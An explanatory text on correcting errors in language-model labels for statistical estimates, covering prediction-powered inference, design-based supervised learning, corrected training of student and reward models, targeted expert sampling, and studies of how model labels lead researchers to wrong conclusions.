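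The standard error has two parts. The difference between expert and model is −1 for 8% of the sample, +1 for 2% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The variance of the model's labels is 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.2176. Then:

standard error = √(0.0964 ÷ 500 + 0.2176 ÷ 10,000) = 1.5 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from about 23% to 29%. With the 500 expert labels alone, the standard error would be √(0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 500), or 2.0 points, and the company would need about 900 expert labels to reduce it to 1.5 points. Adding the model's 10,000 labels therefore reduces the standard error about as much as adding 400 expert labels would. Without correction, the model's labels would give a narrow interval, from 31% to 33%, that doesn't contain the corrected figure.

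A poor model can make the corrected estimate worse than the experts' own. If the model had disagreed with the experts on 30% of the messages, half in each direction, the standard error would be 2.5 points. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a tuning parameter, λ, between 0 and 1:

corrected share = λ × average model label on all messages + average of (expert label − λ × model label) on the sample

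At λ = 0 the formula doesn't use the model's labels, and at λ = 1 it is the original correction. The best value depends on how closely the model's labels follow the experts'. In the first example it is about 0.7, which lowers the standard error from 1.5 to 1.3 points. With the poor model it is about 0.2, and the standard error is 1.9 points, slightly lower than without the model.

Labelling more messages with the model soon stops improving the estimate. In the first example, the standard error would still be about 1.3 points even if the model labelled ten million messages, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 500 expert labels.

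### When the correction is valid

The experts' sample has to be random, with known probabilities of selection. If experts label only messages that customers escalated to a manager, the correction reflects the model's errors on those messages and may be badly wrong for the rest. The sample also has to come from the same stream of messages that the model labels. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) warn in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* that results can mislead when texts change over time, so a correction measured in March may not hold in November.

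The model's errors will look too rare if they are measured on expert labels already used to train it or choose its prompt. The company could reserve some labels for the correction, but that leaves fewer for training. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide the labels into parts, train on all but one part, measure the errors on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. They found that this gave more precise results than setting labels aside. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) uses each label only for training or only for correction, and calculates how many should go to each.

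The correction also assumes that the expert labels are right. If the experts overlook a tenth of the complaints, the corrected share will be about a tenth too low, and the confidence interval won't reflect the error. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) offers a method for projects where ordinary annotators label the sample and an expert reviews only part of their work. It uses the expert's reviews to correct the annotators' labels, then uses those corrected labels to correct the model's.

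The expert can concentrate on texts where the annotators disagree, but every text in the sample needs some chance of review, because two annotators who agree can both be wrong. In tests on simulated data and on Wikipedia comments, the typical error was 10% to 17% smaller than with the expert-reviewed labels alone. Expert review alone would need roughly 23% to 45% more reviewed texts to achieve the same improvement. The gain depends on the annotators' labels being informative, and the method still assumes that the expert's decisions are correct.

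### Comparing groups

Labelling errors are especially misleading when a researcher compares groups. Suppose 25% of messages are complaints in both the north and the south, but sarcastic complaints make up 2% of messages in the north and 8% in the south. A model that misses only the sarcastic complaints would label 23% of northern messages and 17% of southern messages as complaints. If the two regions send equal numbers of messages, the model is 95% accurate, but its labels show a 6-point difference that doesn't exist. Camuffo and colleagues warn that even 95% accurate labels can bias a result if the errors are related to the variables under study.

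Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, give a simulated example in which the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their solution, design-based supervised learning, calculates a corrected value for every text:

corrected value = prediction + (expert label − prediction) ÷ probability of selection

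The second term applies only to texts the experts have labelled. In the simplest version, the prediction is the language model's label. Egami and colleagues instead train another model to predict the expert label from the language model's label and other information about the text. They apply this model only to texts it wasn't trained on.

With 500 of 10,000 messages selected, the probability is 0.05, so dividing by it multiplies each difference by 20. A message that the model wrongly marked as a complaint gets the value 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19, and a complaint that the model missed gets 20. These values make no sense as labels for single messages, but each checked message represents 20 messages, and the average over all 10,000 is again 26%. The company can use the values in a regression, for example to estimate how complaints vary with region and price plan.

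### Correcting the training as well

The same idea can improve a student model. When human and model labels are simply mixed, the model's errors can outweigh the human labels, as happened in the cybersecurity experiment by Kurniawan and colleagues. Corrected training uses this loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce):

corrected loss = average loss on expert labels + λ × (average loss on model labels for the other texts − average loss on model labels for the expert-labelled texts)

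If the experts labelled a random sample, the two averages in brackets are equal in expectation, so the teacher's systematic errors cancel. A good teacher's labels still reduce the random variation. *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (2023) obtained an early version by slightly changing the weights in ordinary mixing. *DeDPO* (2026) explains that unchecked examples keep the model's label, while checked ones get an amplified correction. With 500 expert labels among 10,000 texts, the correction is again multiplied by 20. Xia and colleagues used the same principle to correct preference labels.

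*Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) compared this correction with plain mixing and adjusted λ during training. In one experiment, a student model learned to estimate people's ages from photographs, using about 700 true ages and 16,500 guesses from a teacher model that had seen few people under 30. Plain mixing gave worse results than training on the true ages alone, while the correction gave better results. In simulated data, however, plain mixing did well on a group for which the teacher was perfect.

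Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, trained a reward model on a collection of about 80,000 pairs of answers. Humans gave preference labels for 5% of the training pairs, and a small teacher model labeled the rest. The table shows how often the reward model agreed with human preferences on new pairs.

| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | Plain mixing | Shoham and colleagues' correction | Frankel and colleagues' correction |
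|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% (chance) | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Plain mixing worked almost as well as Shoham and colleagues' correction with the best teacher, but it was worse than ignoring the teacher with the two worst ones. The correction therefore mainly protects against a teacher that turns out to be bad.

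Frankel and colleagues' own method corrects only part of the teacher's bias. Removing a small bias isn't worthwhile if the sample used to estimate it is so small that the correction adds more random error than it removes. With plenty of model labels, the best share of the correction to apply is:

share = B² ÷ (B² + V)

Here B is the teacher's bias and V is the variance that remains after a full correction with the best λ. In the complaint example V is about 0.00016, so it is best to apply 96% of the correction when the bias is 6 points and 39% when it is 1 point. A partial correction makes sense for training, where the aim is an accurate student. A company that publishes a complaint rate should apply the full correction, because a partial one leaves some bias that an ordinary confidence interval doesn't cover.

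In the last row of the table, the teacher agrees with people only half the time, so its labels provide no useful information about their preferences. Frankel and colleagues say that their method then falls back towards the human labels, which should give about 66%, but the table shows 71%. Some of the method's advantage may therefore not come from using the teacher's labels well.

Researchers can also correct the model labels before mixing them with human labels. For *khammoon* (2026), a program that splits Thai words into their smallest meaningful parts, fine-tuning on human labels alone gave an F1 of about 0.997. Adding uncorrected model labels lowered it by 0.0043, which more than doubled the gap to a perfect score. After two rounds of correction, the drop was only 0.0002.

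### Choosing which messages the experts label

With a simple random sample, experts spend most of their time on messages the model got right. The company can instead give messages different chances of selection, as long as it knows each message's chance and weights the results accordingly. For most estimates, the best chance of selection is roughly proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error for that message, which for yes-or-no labels is the square root of the probability that the model is wrong.

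For instance, the model might be wrong on 4% of the 8,000 messages it seems sure about and on 36% of the other 2,000. The square roots of these error rates are 0.2 and 0.6, so each unsure message should be three times as likely to be selected as each sure one. Of 500 expert labels, about 286 would go to sure messages and 214 to unsure ones. Each checked message would represent about 28 messages in the sure group or 9 in the unsure group. These 500 labels would estimate the correction about as precisely as 660 labels on messages chosen with equal chances.

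Checking only the messages the model labels with low confidence would be a mistake. In this example, the model makes 320 errors on messages it labels with high confidence, and the correction would not account for them.

Nobody knows the error probabilities in advance, so Gligorić and colleagues estimate them with a method called confidence-driven inference. They ask the language model for a label and then for the probability that the label is correct. As human labels arrive, a small program learns how the stated confidence relates to actual errors. They use its predictions to set each later text's chance of being selected for human labeling. They also tune λ so that bad model labels do little harm.

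They tested the method with GPT-4o on five quantities from social science, using 500 human labels for each. A gain of 30% in the table means the result was as precise as one from 650 human labels alone. The last column shows how often a 90% confidence interval based only on GPT-4o's labels contained the value calculated from all the human labels.

| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, equal chances and λ = 1 | Model-only intervals that were right |
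|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between affirming words and agreement that global warming is serious | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning news | 64% | 61% | 90% |

Relying on GPT-4o alone worked worst for the headlines about global warming, where it got the direction of the relationship wrong. Yet GPT-4o agreed with the human labels more on these headlines (kappa of 0.57) than in the other two settings. Good agreement on individual texts therefore doesn't guarantee a correct result.

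The confidence-driven method both chooses texts by the model's stated confidence and tunes λ, so comparing it with the other correction method doesn't show how much choosing by confidence helps on its own. For right-leaning news, the two changes together added almost nothing. If the model's stated confidence isn't informative, the uneven sampling can give a less precise result than giving every text an equal chance of selection.

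### Wrong conclusions from model labels

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human and model labels and checked whether both gave a statistically significant difference in the same direction.

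| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, so it gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. By this measure, the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The smallest models did so about half the time, which is hardly better than random labels.

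These figures treat the regression on human labels as correct, but chance can determine whether that regression finds a significant effect when the effect is close to the significance threshold. Errors were most common near the threshold, where false positives approached 70%. Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for this uncertainty, and errors also occurred far from the threshold.

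Common quality checks did not rule out wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels had an F1 of 0.93 but still led to wrong conclusions half the time. The risk was unrelated to how well human annotators agreed, and even models that passed the alternative annotator test could produce wrong conclusions. Researchers could also deliberately choose a model and prompt that give the result they want. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination they try.

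Human labels greatly reduced false positives. A random sample of 100 human labels, used without any model labels, kept the false positive rate at around 10%. Mixing human and model labels without a correction left it at 30% to 38%. Confidence-driven inference lowered it to about the intended 5% with 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially. But the corrected methods missed a much larger share of real effects, up to 60 percentage points more than uncorrected mixing.

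A corrected confidence interval accounts for uncertainty about the model's errors, so it is wide when there are few expert labels. Suppose the telephone company compares complaint rates in two regions, with 5,000 model-labelled messages from each and the same error rates as in the first example. With the model's labels alone, any difference above about 1.8 percentage points counts as significant, so a small difference in the model's error rates between regions can look like a real difference in complaints. With 250 expert labels per region and the original correction, the difference has to exceed about 5.7 points. A true difference of 4 points would then reach significance only 28% of the time, compared with about 17% using the expert labels alone.

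In this example the correction still works better than using the expert labels alone, but Baumann and colleagues found the reverse on average. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model. This may be partly because the human sample could make up as much as 70% of a dataset, which leaves little for model labels to add. When very few human labels were available, adding labels from a strong model could reduce the risk.

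Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*. They tested both correction methods on four datasets, using labels from models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. On average, both methods came closer to the result from a fully expert-labelled dataset than the expert sample alone did. Design-based supervised learning was usually the better of the two, but it did worse than the expert sample alone on a dataset about misinformation, and the researchers couldn't identify why. They used at least 200 expert labels because the corrections became unstable with fewer.

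Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the reference, while Baumann and colleagues checked whether it fell on the right side of a threshold. A company that needs a complaint rate can expect a correction to help if it has a few hundred expert labels. A researcher testing for a small effect should also calculate the result from the expert labels alone, and may need many more of them.

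All the models in Baumann and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier, and today's models would probably make fewer errors. But the gains from larger models were already shrinking. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk for Llama by only 5 points. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that leading models still disagreed widely, and that the choice of model could change the result of a later analysis.
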